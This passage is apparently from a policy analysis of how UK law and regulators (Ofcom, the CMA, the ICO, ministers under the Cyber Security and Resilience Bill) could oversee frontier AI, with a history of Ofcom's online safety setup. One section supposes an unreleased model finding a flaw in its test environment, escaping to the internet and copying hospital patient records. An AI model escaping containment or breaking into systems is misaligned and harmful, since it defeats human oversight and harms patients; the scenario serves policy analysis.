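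The Crime and Policing Act also criminalised making or supplying tools that produce fake nude images, and required platforms to remove, within 48 hours, intimate images shared without consent. These provisions target particular products and content and do not regulate the training or testing of general-purpose models.

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 added section 214A, which lets ministers require specified internet services to keep out children below a certain age or restrict particular features, for example with curfews or screen time limits. Ministers can also change the age, currently 13, at which a child may consent to a company's use of personal data, and set different ages for different services. The Act required a progress report before 29 July 2026 and regulations within 12 months of that report, so the regulations are due by the end of July 2027 at the latest. They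 could change how a developer offers a chatbot to teenagers, but they wouldn't give a regulator any information about what the underlying model can do.

Both Acts make it more likely that Ofcom will deal regularly with AI companies, and both expand its work on content and children. People worried about mandate creep therefore have reason to ask whether Ofcom can take on frontier models as well, while supporters of using an existing regulator can cite the Acts as evidence that developers will be dealing with Ofcom anyway.

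### The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would amend, require operators of essential services in transport, energy, water, health and digital infrastructure to manage cyber risks. They also cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Sector regulators share enforcement. Ofcom oversees digital infrastructure, and the Information Commissioner's Office oversees the online services, including cloud providers.

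As introduced, the bill would extend regulation to data centres and firms that manage other companies' computer systems. Regulators could also designate a company as a critical supplier if its failure could disrupt an essential service badly enough to harm the economy or daily life. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) list clauses on charges, information sharing, demands for information, fines and appeals. The bill therefore already contained some provisions for supervising suppliers when AI was added a year later.

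On 12 October 2026, the government announced that it would explore changes to the bill and the wider regime to deal with loss of control, in which an autonomous AI system evades human oversight. It would also look at how companies could identify and report near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Ministers tabled the AI clause a week later.

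Smith reads the clause broadly, to include sanctions for developers that refuse an inspection or a test. That sounds far wider than the aim Telecompaper reported, which was to understand incidents, but the two accounts may be compatible. A power to investigate an incident is of little use without a power to inspect the system that caused it, and an inspection power can be wide even if ministers intend to use it only after incidents.

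According to Smith, ministers hold the power. Smith does not describe any new role for AISI, but it has the engineers who could carry out a test, and a minister could presumably ask it to help. Sector regulators may also be involved, because they designate critical suppliers. If an electricity company depended on an AI model, the energy regulator might bring the model's developer into the regime. For a data centre, the regulator might be Ofcom, which the original bill made a joint regulator of data centres with the science secretary. One developer could then face several regulators and a minister over the same model.

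The connection to essential services is also the clause's main limit. The bill protects the networks and information systems on which those services depend, so whether it covers a developer depends on who uses the developer's product. A new company with a very capable model but no important British customers could fall outside it. So might a model that gave dangerous advice on biology, because it would pose no obvious cyber risk to an essential service such as a power station. It is also unclear how far ministers could test a model that a critical supplier had not yet released, since no essential service would depend on it.

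Smith's main objection is that the clause would reduce Britain's access to AI models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. The British figure predates the clause, so it can't show how many more products companies would hold back if ministers could inspect them.

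Ministers tabled the AI clause late, after MPs had completed their work on the bill on 16 June 2026 and the Lords had begun detailed scrutiny in Grand Committee on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's official record of the bill's stages, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The Lords committee that examines powers delegated to ministers had reported in July, three months before the clause existed. Smith wrote on 24 October that a debate on 26 October was likely to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. If the Lords add the clause, MPs must still approve it, but they often consider Lords changes in a single short debate.

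The Cabinet Office said officials would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures. But ministers had asked Parliament for the power before consulting on the secondary legislation that would set out how they would use it. This order is common in technical regulation, but it means MPs have to judge the power by the most it would allow ministers to do.

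### Powers to stop a system under the same bill

The bill would also let ministers give directions to regulated organisations on national security grounds. In February 2026 a minister told MPs that ministers could use this power regardless of who was causing the threat, provided the legal tests were met, and that advice from the intelligence agency GCHQ would inform each decision (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026)). A threat from an AI agent could therefore justify a direction even if no hostile state was behind it. The direction would go to a regulated organisation, such as a hospital or an energy company, and would reach the AI developer directly only if the developer was itself regulated.

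Amendments published in August went further by letting ministers order essential services to stop using technology from companies they considered a national security risk, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026). The amendment list also included a requirement for regulated AI services to prove that they could not conduct or support attacks. That would be a very demanding standard for a general-purpose model, because finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it.

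*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that by early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Members of the House of Lords wanted an explicit emergency power, often called a kill switch (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel had drafted one for the Commons. Under *Alex Sobel's amendment*, regulations could let ministers direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems those centres use or deploy, in an AI security or operational emergency. Peers were still asking for such a power in September, so MPs had evidently not put it in the bill.

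Sobel's proposal would work best for data centres in Britain. Most frontier companies run their models largely from other countries, and a British order to shut down a data centre in Texas, for example, would depend on American cooperation. A minister could still cut off British customers, which would limit the damage in Britain but not stop the model.

### Competition, consumer and data protection law

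The CMA can demand documents and interview staff when it investigates anti-competitive behaviour or a merger. Its widest technical powers come from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets it designate a very large firm as having strategic market status in a digital activity, such as search, and then set rules for the firm's conduct. It can also require the firm to carry out a specified test or demonstration, or to commission a skilled person's report. These powers must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency for users. The CMA could therefore study whether a search company's AI answers favoured the company's own products, but it would struggle to justify a test of whether the model could attack a bank.

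The CMA can also use consumer law, which lets it fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. It could act, for example, if a developer falsely advertised a chatbot as independently tested. A developer that made no promises about safety would face little risk of enforcement under this law.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has authority whenever a developer processes personal data covered by British law, which can include collecting text about people to train a model. It can demand information, carry out a compulsory audit and require a report from an approved expert. If it finds a breach, it can order the company to stop processing the data and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. An order to stop processing could keep a model off the British market. But the ICO would have to base the order on people's data rights, so it might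 have no grounds to act against an extremely dangerous model trained entirely on lawful data.

These powers matter more for products that act on a customer's behalf. On 16 November 2026, the heads of the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority, the ICO and Ofcom told ministers in a letter that firms had to meet their existing legal obligations before launching personal AI agents (described in KBY Technologies, *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, 2026). An agent that reads email and buys things raises privacy, consumer protection and payment questions that these regulators already know how to handle.

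### A model that escapes before release

Suppose a developer in California with an office in London is testing an unreleased model. The model finds a flaw in its test environment and reaches the internet. Engineers notice after six hours and shut it down, and it has touched nobody else's systems.

No British regulator would have a general right to be told about this. The Online Safety Act doesn't apply to the model because there is no service and no user. If the developer also runs a covered search chatbot, Ofcom could ask whether it planned to use the same model there, but only as far as the answer mattered for online safety. The sections added in April 2026 would not help, since the model has no customers and no children can use it. The CMA would have no competition or consumer case, and the ICO would need reason to think that personal data was involved. AISI could ask for the logs, but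 the developer would not have to provide them.

Suppose that during those six hours the model broke into a hospital trust in Manchester and copied patient records. The hospital would probably have to report the breach to the ICO within 72 hours, and if the attack disrupted care seriously enough, it would also have to notify its NIS regulator. If the ICO suspected a breach of data protection law, it could require anyone who might help its investigation, including the developer, to explain how the records had left the hospital and where they were now. Whether the developer was legally responsible for the copied data would be open to argument, because nobody at the company had decided to collect it. The Computer Misuse Act raises a similar problem, because its basic hacking offence requires a person who intends to gain access and knows that the access is unauthorised.

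The NIS Regulations would require the developer itself to report the incident only if it ran a regulated service, such as a large cloud business, and the incident substantially affected that service. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the developer might count as a critical supplier if essential services depended on its other models. On Smith's reading of the October clause, ministers could then inspect the company and require tests. If they feared a second attack, they could perhaps direct the hospital to disconnect from the developer's products. The hospital could not stop the developer from restarting the unreleased model in California.

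The table shows the legal position after the hospital attack. The entries for the bill show what its powers would allow if Parliament passed them in the form reported in 2026.

| Source of power | Who holds it | Demand information from the developer | Test the escaped model | Halt its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | AISI | Can only ask | If the developer agrees | No |
| Online Safety Act | Ofcom | Only for online safety work | No, unless it runs in a covered service | Only by restricting a covered service, through a court |
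| Section 216A, once regulations exist | Ministers make the rules, Ofcom probably enforces | Only about services within the regulations | Not before release | Not before release |
| NIS Regulations | Sector regulators and the ICO | Only if the developer runs a regulated service | No | No |
| October clause of the bill, on Smith's reading | Ministers | If the developer is a critical supplier | Possibly | Unclear, though ministers could impose sanctions |
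| National security directions in the bill | Ministers | Mainly from regulated organisations | No | Could stop regulated organisations using the developer's products |
| Competition and consumer law | CMA | Only for a competition or consumer case | Only for competition purposes, at a designated firm | No general power |
| Data protection law | ICO | Yes, about the patient data | Can audit the use of data, not dangerous capabilities | Can stop unlawful processing of personal data |

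The ICO has the clearest right to ask questions, more because the incident involved hospital records than because it involved an AI model. If the model had disabled a factory's machinery without copying any personal data, the ICO would have had little to do.

### What a bill would need to contain

A bill that gave Ofcom oversight of frontier AI would first have to place duties on the developer of a model, whether or not it also ran a service. The bill would need to define the models covered, probably by measured capability as well as the computing power used in training, and let ministers or Ofcom update that definition without another Act. The duties would have to begin before release and cover internal use, because otherwise the law would not cover a model that escaped before release.

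The bill would also need to rest on a link to Britain that a foreign developer could not easily avoid, most obviously offering a model to British customers, directly or through another company. To cover a model still being tested in California, Parliament could allow the developer to offer it in Britain only if the developer had reported serious incidents during development. This would be easier to enforce than regulating the laboratory directly, but it would not cover a developer with no plans to sell in Britain.

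Ofcom's existing information powers would be a sound starting point for drafting the bill, since they already cover specified tests. For frontier models, the bill would have to add access to unreleased models, versions without safeguards and the developer's own test records, and specify who could run the tests. If oversight were split, AISI would run them, and the bill would have to give AISI a statutory function and settle what it could pass to Ofcom. Ofcom would also have to share information with AISI. The Communications Act 2003 restricts what Ofcom may disclose about a business without its consent, and most of the exceptions relate to functions under particular laws, so AISI's current lack of a statutory function could hinder that sharing.

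A reporting duty would have to cover near misses. Parliament could copy the deadlines in the NIS bill as introduced, which allowed 24 hours for a first notice and 72 hours for a full account. Companies would then not have to follow a second timetable. A single body should receive each report and pass it on. Otherwise the developer in the hospital example might have to notify Ofcom, the ICO and a minister separately while its engineers were still trying to contain the model.

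The power to stop a release would need the most careful drafting. Court orders under the Online Safety Act restrict services already running, and Ofcom normally has to build a case before seeking one. A frontier regulator would need the power to issue temporary orders within hours, with a high threshold and a quick route to a tribunal. Developers of open-weight models would have to give notice before publication. Parliament would also have to decide how closely judges could re-examine the evidence. When a company challenges one of Ofcom's online safety decisions, the Upper Tribunal mainly asks whether Ofcom acted lawfully and rationally. If a bill copied that standard, Ofcom's technical judgement would be hard to overturn.

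The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggested a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, in addition to specific rules. Such a duty could cover dangers nobody foresaw when Parliament passed the law, but companies would be unsure what it required until they had detailed codes of practice. Ofcom has written codes under the Online Safety Act, but for frontier models it would need help from people who know which tests work.

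Some provisions would be needed only if Parliament chose an existing regulator. Parliament would have to amend Ofcom's general duties, which concern communications, to clearly include preventing severe harm from AI. It would also need to let Ofcom charge AI developers fees, and ideally reserve those fees for AI work, so that developers did not pay for the regulation of broadcasters and telecoms companies, or the reverse. The bill would also have to state which regulator leads when a frontier model causes harm in a sector that already has its own regulator, and require the others to share what they know.

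## How Ofcom was given online safety and how long it took

British ministers faced a very similar choice in 2019 over who would regulate social networks and search engines. They considered a new body but chose Ofcom, partly because they expected this to be quicker than creating one. Even so, almost six years passed between the announcement of the policy and the first duty Ofcom could enforce.

### The options in 2019

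The UK government's *Online Harms White Paper* of April 2019 proposed a legal duty of care, which would require online companies to take reasonable steps to protect their users, and an independent regulator to enforce it. Ministers left open whether to create a new regulator or use an existing one. They thought a new body would have a clear remit and could give the industry fresh leadership, but would cost more, take longer to start work and complicate an already crowded field. An existing regulator would already have credibility and experience, but would need room for the extra work.

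Ministers also considered interim arrangements in case they chose a new body. Ofcom could do the job for a limited period, or a shadow body could start preparing before the new regulator had legal powers. A shadow body could have done some of what Ofcom later did in advance, which matters for any comparison of speed.

A month earlier, the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications had proposed a different division of labour in *Regulating in a digital world* (2019). The committee counted more than a dozen regulators with some digital remit and none with complete oversight, according to UK Parliament's *It's time to rein in big tech, says Lords committee* (2019). It wanted a new Digital Authority to sit above the regulators and coordinate them, while Ofcom would enforce a duty of care on platforms, as Walker (2019) reported in *Lords push for new regulator to oversee control of internet*.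 Ministers never created the Digital Authority.

The duty of care owed much to Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, who developed the idea for the charity Carnegie UK Trust. They wanted Ofcom to enforce it. Ofcom already regulated harmful material on television and radio, had a strong research department and was used to dealing with multinational companies, and they thought it was big enough to add a new unit without destabilising the organisation.

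### Why ministers chose Ofcom

The consultation ran from 8 April to 1 July 2019 and drew more than 2,400 responses. According to the UK government's initial response to the *Online Harms White Paper* (2020), only 38% of the people and organisations using the online portal answered the question about the regulator's identity, and 62% of those wanted a new public body. This is weak evidence of public opinion, since only about a quarter of portal users asked for a new body, but ministers did choose Ofcom against the preference of most who answered.

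Supporters of a new body mostly wanted a regulator that would concentrate on technology and online safety, and a few worried about overloading an existing one. Those who preferred an existing body valued its experience and expected it to be cheaper. They suggested Ofcom most often, but also frequently named the Information Commissioner's Office and the police. In meetings with officials, most groups were neutral. The big technology companies generally had no preference, provided the regulator had the necessary expertise and resources. Several children's charities cared more about speed and asked for an interim body.

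On 12 February 2020, ministers announced that they were "minded to" appoint Ofcom as the online regulator. A minister told Parliament that Ofcom had the "expertise, experience and independence" for the role (Parallel Parliament, 2020). The UK government explained that Ofcom had handled difficult, high-profile jobs such as regulating the BBC, and already knew many of the large online companies. It said Ofcom had also dealt with, and collected fees from, large numbers of small businesses when licensing radio spectrum, and that it concentrated its investigations where the risk was greatest, as the online regulator would have to do. Ministers also wanted to make quick progress and avoid adding another regulator to the field. Ofcom (2020) welcomed the announcement and offered to consider voluntary steps before any law passed.

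When ministers confirmed the choice in December 2020, they put more weight on speed than they had before. An existing regulator could "begin preparations now", according to the UK government's full response to the *Online Harms White Paper*, whereas a new one would first have had to be set up. Ministers also pointed to Ofcom's history of taking on new work. Parliament had created it by merging five communications regulators, then given it responsibility for post in 2011 and the BBC in 2017. In November 2020 it had also begun to regulate video-sharing platforms established in Britain. Ministers presented this record as proof that Ofcom could adapt, but it could also be used to support concerns about mandate creep.

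The video-sharing role gave Ofcom practice for online safety on a smaller scale. Like the online safety role, it was about whether platforms had good systems for protecting users, but it covered far fewer companies, all with some presence in Britain. Ofcom learned in the first year that it had put too little effort into dealing with the companies, so it planned a dedicated supervision team for online safety.

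### How long each stage took

The White Paper is the natural starting point for measuring setup time because the government announced the new regulatory function in it. The table counts calendar months.

| Event | Date | Months since the White Paper | Months since the Act became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government publishes the White Paper | April 2019 | 0 | – |
| Ministers say they favour Ofcom | February 2020 | 10 | – |
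| Ministers confirm Ofcom | December 2020 | 20 | – |
| Government publishes a draft bill | May 2021 | 25 | – |
| Government introduces the bill | March 2022 | 35 | – |
| The Online Safety Act becomes law | October 2023 | 54 | 0 |
| Duties begin for publishers of pornography | January 2025 | 69 | 15 |
| Illegal content duties begin | March 2025 | 71 | 17 |
| Child safety duties begin | July 2025 | 75 | 21 |
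| Ofcom issues its first fine under the Act | October 2025 | 78 | 24 |

The usual start date for the regime is March 2025, when social networks and search services had to begin protecting users from illegal content. Publishers of pornography came under their own duties slightly earlier, and Ofcom began checking their compliance in January under its *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025). Setup took 69 months, measured to that first enforceable duty, and 54 of those months passed before there was a law.

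Ofcom was responsible for very little of the 54 months. Ministers took 35 months to turn the White Paper into a bill, during which there was a general election and the worst of the pandemic. Parliament then took 19 months to pass it. When the government introduced the bill in March 2022, it expected royal assent the following February, according to the National Audit Office's *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023), but assent came eight months after that.

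Ministers were partly responsible for the time this took, because they kept changing the bill. After MPs and peers had examined the draft, ministers added duties on fraudulent advertising and pornography. In November 2022 they dropped the duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults, which had worried defenders of free speech, and put weaker ones in their place. More amendments followed in June 2023, including a power for Ofcom to obtain information about a child's social media use when a coroner asked for it. The Conservative Party also changed prime minister twice in 2022, which probably added to the delay.

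Ofcom's stage began when the Act became law on 26 October 2023. Ofcom opened its consultation on illegal content two weeks later. It had originally planned to take up to 100 days from the start of its powers, but it used the bill's delays to get ahead. The consultation closed on 23 February 2024, and Ofcom published the finished codes of practice that December. Companies then had three months to assess their risks. The ten months between the consultation closing and the codes being published are the part of the timetable most clearly under Ofcom's control. If Ofcom had done that work in half the time, the illegal content duties could have started about five months sooner, which would have shortened the 71 months by about 7%.

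Ofcom also met its legal deadline. Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, reminded a parliamentary committee that Parliament had allowed 18 months for the main codes. Ofcom finished the illegal content codes four months early and the children's codes a few days before the deadline.

The later parts of the regime slipped. In June 2023, Ofcom expected the whole regime to be working in 2025. By February 2024, the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine public spending, was told to expect this in 2026, according to LBC's *New online safety law may disappoint public without ‘tangible’ change, say MPs*. Some of this work depended on ministers as well as Ofcom. For example, the largest services have extra duties, but ministers had to define those services in secondary legislation.

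Nobody can observe how long a new regulator would have taken, so the time ministers saved by choosing Ofcom can only be estimated roughly. If a new regulator, even with a shadow body preparing the way, had needed an extra year after the Act passed to reach the point Ofcom had reached, setup would have taken 81 months instead of 69. Choosing Ofcom would then have saved 12 months, or about 15%. That is a useful saving, but much smaller than the 35 months ministers spent getting a bill ready, which the choice of regulator did almost nothing to shorten.

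### Staff, money and the price of a slow bill

Ofcom had almost 960 staff in spring 2020. By March 2023, seven months before the Act became law, it had 346 people working on online safety and had just raised its estimate of how many it would need to more than 450. The National Audit Office attributed the increase to the new supervision team and to the duties ministers had added to the bill. It judged that Ofcom had made a good start and had done what it reasonably could by that point.

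This record supports both sides of the argument about using existing regulators. Ofcom could advertise jobs, sign leases and pay people three years before it had any online safety powers, which would have been hard for a body that did not yet exist. But most of the expertise came from outside. Ofcom needed people who understood content moderation and machine learning, so it hired from Google, Meta, the National Crime Agency, other regulators and children's charities. Ofcom itself contributed its reputation as an employer, a legal department and a working payroll.

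Even the saving on overheads was smaller than one might expect. Corporate roles made up 44% of the people Ofcom hired for online safety in 2021–22, and it had to develop five new computer platforms. A new body would presumably have needed more of both, but Ofcom's experience suggests that an existing regulator can't count on running a large new function with the human resources and finance staff it already has.

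Ofcom also changed its mind about how to organise the work. In September 2020 it restructured to make online safety part of the whole organisation, which should have helped staff share knowledge. After a review in 2022, it created a separate Online Safety Group with its own director. The group started work in April 2023 and took charge of policy, strategy and supervision. Ofcom expected it to respond faster to new harms, and seems to have accepted some loss of shared knowledge so that the group could focus on online safety.

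The auditors did not examine whether Ofcom's work on telecoms or broadcasting suffered during this period. Their report therefore can't settle the argument about mandate creep, but it shows how the online safety duty kept growing before Ofcom began to enforce it.

The bill's delays were expensive. In autumn 2021, Ofcom expected to spend £111 million on online safety by March 2024. By spring 2023, it expected to spend £169 million by March 2025.

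| Financial year | Estimate in autumn 2021 (£ million) | Estimate in March 2023 (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2021–22 | 19.2 | 14.7 |
| 2022–23 | 41.6 | 38.2 |
| 2023–24 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| 2024–25 | No estimate | 66.0 |
| Total | 110.5 | 168.6 |

The expected cost of the four years in both estimates fell by £8 million, but the total rose because the new estimate included a fifth year before companies started contributing. That year cost £66 million, or about £5.5 million a month, some of it for the wider duties that ministers had added. Ofcom also told the auditors that staff might lose interest or leave if the bill was delayed further.

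Companies were supposed to pay for all of Ofcom's online safety work through fees. Until the fees began, the government let Ofcom keep money from radio spectrum licences that it would otherwise have passed to the Treasury, so taxpayers were in effect lending the regime its start-up costs. Ministers first planned to charge fees from 2024–25, but the start date moved to 2025–26 and then to 2026–27, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2024), the official replies to the Public Accounts Committee. The committee thought Ofcom might not recover its set-up costs until 2033, LBC reported. Fines do not help Ofcom recover these costs, because they go to the Treasury.

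The Public Accounts Committee (2023) had questioned Ofcom and its sponsoring department that December, and it published its conclusions in February 2024. It thought Ofcom was unclear about how it would find companies that broke the rules and when it would use its powers against them. It also wanted Ofcom and the department to audit their skills regularly, including those of their boards, starting within a year of the Act. They refused, saying they already planned their workforces regularly, in Ofcom's case every six months. A workforce plan is not quite the same as a skills audit, because it lists the posts that managers believe they need, and managers who do not understand a technology well may leave out the most important ones.

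### Enforcement up to late 2026

Ofcom imposed its first fine under the Act in October 2025, charging the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer a demand for information. A year later, Griffiths (2026), the director of Ofcom's online safety group, reported in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Two of the providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount fined.

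Griffiths explained, fairly convincingly, that Ofcom had concentrated on small services that posed particular risks, the vast majority of them abroad. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send in bailiffs. Otherwise, it must find out who owns the company and where the money is, then hope that a foreign court will recognise a British judgment. Some providers have registered in places that ask for very little information about owners to avoid such enforcement.

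Unpaid fines are a poor measure of whether companies changed their behaviour. On 4 September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having had no age checks and a further £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. The provider had introduced age checks by then, so children will be better protected than before even if it never pays. But if it doesn't pay, other providers may conclude that they can safely wait until Ofcom starts an investigation before introducing them.

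Other services left the UK, including the video site BitChute, which blocked British users in April 2025 and blamed the Act. Ofcom accepts this because people in Britain can no longer easily reach the service, but it leaves a gap in the law. Ofcom can ask a court to restrict a service only while the service is breaking its duties, so it can't do this to a site that has blocked British users, even if the site refuses to pay its fine and can reopen to them at any time.

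Griffiths suggested several changes to close that gap. Ofcom would like to seek court orders against a service that has left but could easily return, or one that has simply not paid. It would also like a lower standard of evidence for interim orders. At present it has to show that a breach is likely, which takes nearly as much evidence as a full order. Courts would still control the process and be fairly slow, so Griffiths also raised the possibility of letting Ofcom itself order a company to act immediately in an urgent case.

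By autumn 2026, Ofcom was spending more of its effort on large companies. In September it began investigating whether Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, was keeping children away from pornography (Ofcom, 2026). In October it received the first of X's quarterly reports on its handling of suspected hate and terror content that users report (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom was also still investigating X over the Grok chatbot. In November it tightened its rules on child sexual abuse material (Ofcom, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026). Griffiths expects large firms to be more likely to pay their fines. That is plausible, but they can also afford long appeals, and in 2026 it was too early to know how Ofcom would do against them.

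### Too slow, or too heavy-handed

Many critics think Ofcom has been timid. The Public Accounts Committee called the April 2025 deadline for the main codes the "bare minimum" and warned that the public would be disappointed if nothing visibly improved. According to the Jersey Evening Post, Ofcom's spokesperson replied that the same MPs had recognised its "swift start". Both statements can be true, because the process was always going to be slow even though Ofcom moved through it quickly.

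A more serious complaint is about the content of Ofcom's codes. A company that follows a code is treated as having met its duties, so it has little reason to do anything the code leaves out. In a Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act* (2025), an MP argued that Ofcom had misread the Act and that its codes ignored some of the provisions meant to make services safer for children, so services would ignore them too. The MP also objected to Ofcom's reading of proportionality, the principle that safety measures should be reasonable when set against the benefits of a service. Ofcom has since tightened some of its rules, which answers part of this criticism and may concede that some of it was right.

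Ofcom has reason to be careful, because it must consult before it issues a code and a company can challenge a measure that Ofcom can't justify with evidence. HM Treasury recorded Ofcom's stated policy as using its enforcement powers where appropriate, reasonable and proportionate. But this caution means the codes tend to contain measures that already have evidence behind them, while measures against new kinds of harm have to wait.

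Other critics complain instead that the Act burdens free speech and reaches too far into American companies. In August 2025, the American forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in a US federal court, arguing that it could not enforce British rules against speech that the US constitution protects. The same month, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission warned American technology companies that they might break US law if they censored Americans or weakened Americans' privacy to satisfy foreign laws, including the Online Safety Act. Ofcom replies that the Act requires a service with links to Britain to protect its users in Britain, wherever the company is based, but not its users elsewhere.

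That is a reasonable account of the law, and most of this criticism applies more fairly to Parliament, which wrote the Act, than to Ofcom. The complaint about burden applies more directly to Ofcom. Companies told the National Audit Office that they appreciated Ofcom's efforts to talk to them, but some gave examples of information requests that would take a lot of work to answer. Ofcom also had to produce more than 40 regulatory documents, including codes, guidance and registers of risk. A volunteer who runs a small forum can't pay lawyers to read them all, as a large company can.

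Long, detailed codes help explain both criticisms. They take time to write, which makes Ofcom look slow, and time to follow, which makes it look heavy-handed. A regulator with fewer companies to oversee could rely more on direct supervision and less on written codes.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Several of the reasons ministers gave in 2020 are weaker for frontier AI. Ofcom's experience with thousands of small businesses is of little use in a field with a handful of developers. Its background in harmful broadcasts was close to online safety but has little in common with testing whether a model can help somebody attack a computer network. Ofcom does know some of the companies, since it already regulates Google and X, which both have links to frontier models. Its habit of concentrating on the largest risks would also be useful, though a new regulator could do the same.

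Ofcom estimated early on that more than 100,000 services might fall under the Online Safety Act, most of them abroad and unfamiliar with Ofcom, and it had to build automated systems to identify and monitor them. A frontier AI regulator would have few enough companies to monitor that it could list them on one page. Fines should also be easier to collect, because the leading developers want British customers and several have offices in the country. Ofcom's 2% collection rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it would collect fines from them.

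When a dangerous website blocks British users, Ofcom has achieved most of what it wanted. But if a frontier AI developer withholds a model from Britain, hospitals and businesses lose a useful product, and the danger may remain because an AI agent running abroad can still attack British computers. Ofcom's threat to restrict an online service is persuasive because the aim is to protect British users, but carrying out the same threat against an AI developer would sometimes hurt Britain more than the company.

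The timetable is a more useful precedent for frontier AI, and it should worry supporters of either kind of regulator. If a frontier AI bill took as long as the Online Safety Act to get from announcement to law, the choice of regulator would have little effect on when enforcement began. A narrower bill might pass much faster. The Online Safety Act covered terrorism, fraud, pornography and the speech of millions of people, while a frontier AI bill would regulate a few companies and raise fewer questions about free expression. It would probably still attract amendments, particularly if a serious AI incident happened while it was in Parliament.

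Even the 15 months between the Act and its first enforceable duty would be a long time in AI, where developers may replace a model two or three times in that period. Some of the wait was due to the Act itself, which prevented companies' main duties from being enforced until Ofcom had finished the relevant codes and guidance. A frontier AI bill could avoid this delay for simpler duties, such as reporting serious incidents. Parliament could define a serious incident and set the reporting deadline in the bill, so that reporting began within weeks, and leave the regulator to develop codes for testing, which is harder.

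Ofcom's early start is also worth copying, if the regulator chooses carefully what to prepare. Ofcom began its research with illegal content and child protection, which were likely to survive any rewriting of the bill, so it had wasted little work when ministers dropped the duties on legal but harmful content. For frontier AI, the equivalent would be to start with incident reporting and access to models, which appear in most proposals, and to leave licensing or pre-release approval until Parliament had decided whether to require them. Ministers would have to fund this work in advance and accept that each month of delay in Parliament would cost more once the regulator had hired its staff.

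The biggest difference from 2020 is that a public body, AISI, already tests frontier AI companies' products. No public body was doing this for social media in 2020, so Ofcom had to recruit its experts one by one while the bill went through Parliament. A frontier AI regulator could draw on AISI from its first day, if the law settled what AISI was allowed to share. This would help Ofcom, which lacks that expertise, but it would help a new body just as much, so an existing regulator would have less of a head start.

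## The Competition and Markets Authority and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Like Ofcom, the CMA built a team for a new digital regime years before Parliament gave it the powers to run one. The CMA's regime covers a few very large firms, so it is more like frontier AI oversight than Ofcom's work with thousands of websites is. Since 2020, the DRCF has been the main place where the CMA, Ofcom and two other regulators work together on AI, though it has no regime of its own.

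### The Digital Markets Unit

In November 2020, ministers announced that a Digital Markets Unit inside the CMA would oversee the most powerful technology firms. The unit opened in April 2021 without statutory powers. Competition regulators had traditionally waited for a firm to break the law before acting. Will Hayter, the unit's senior director, told MPs in October 2023 that this approach had not worked well in fast-moving markets, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence* (2023).

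The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA act earlier, but only once it has given a company strategic market status. According to Macfarlanes' *Key takeaways from the CMA's first round of SMS designations*, the company must have "substantial and entrenched market power" and a "position of strategic significance" in a digital activity. Its turnover must also exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in Britain. The CMA began investigating Google's search business two weeks after it gained these powers and designated Google in October 2025. Later that month, it designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms.

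| Event | Date | Months since the announcement | Months since the Act became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers announce the Digital Markets Unit | November 2020 | 0 | – |
| The unit opens without powers | April 2021 | 5 | – |
| Government introduces the bill | April 2023 | 29 | – |
| The Act becomes law | May 2024 | 42 | 0 |
| The CMA's digital markets powers begin | January 2025 | 50 | 8 |
| The CMA designates Google's search business | October 2025 | 59 | 17 |
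| First major decision on Google's conduct in search | June 2026 | 67 | 25 |

The total is close to the 69 months that the Online Safety Act took, but the CMA waited less time for a law and took longer after it passed. Designation alone obliges a firm to report some takeovers in advance, so a strict count of setup time would stop at designation, after 59 months. The first major decision on how Google runs its search engine came eight months later.

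Much of the delay after the Act came from the legal test. The CMA has nine months to decide whether a firm qualifies, and it used all but a few days of that time on Google, even though CMA (2025) figures put the company's share of British searches above 90%. It gathered evidence from more than 80 interested parties. It then consulted on the rules and held roundtables on each in February 2026, according to the CMA's *Google's general search and search advertising services*. When an MP asked in 2023 how fast the unit could respond to a product launched three weeks earlier, Hayter replied that in many cases an assessment would take the full nine months. A frontier AI law could avoid this step by defining the models it covers, so that nobody would have to prove anything about a developer's market before regulating it.

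### How the CMA has dealt with AI

Google's designation covers AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, and AI Mode, which answers searches in conversation. It excludes the Gemini assistant, although the CMA is keeping that under review because the market is changing. Google uses Gemini models in all three products, so the same model can fall inside or outside the regime depending on the product. Similarly, a chatbot's ability to search the web can bring it under the Online Safety Act.

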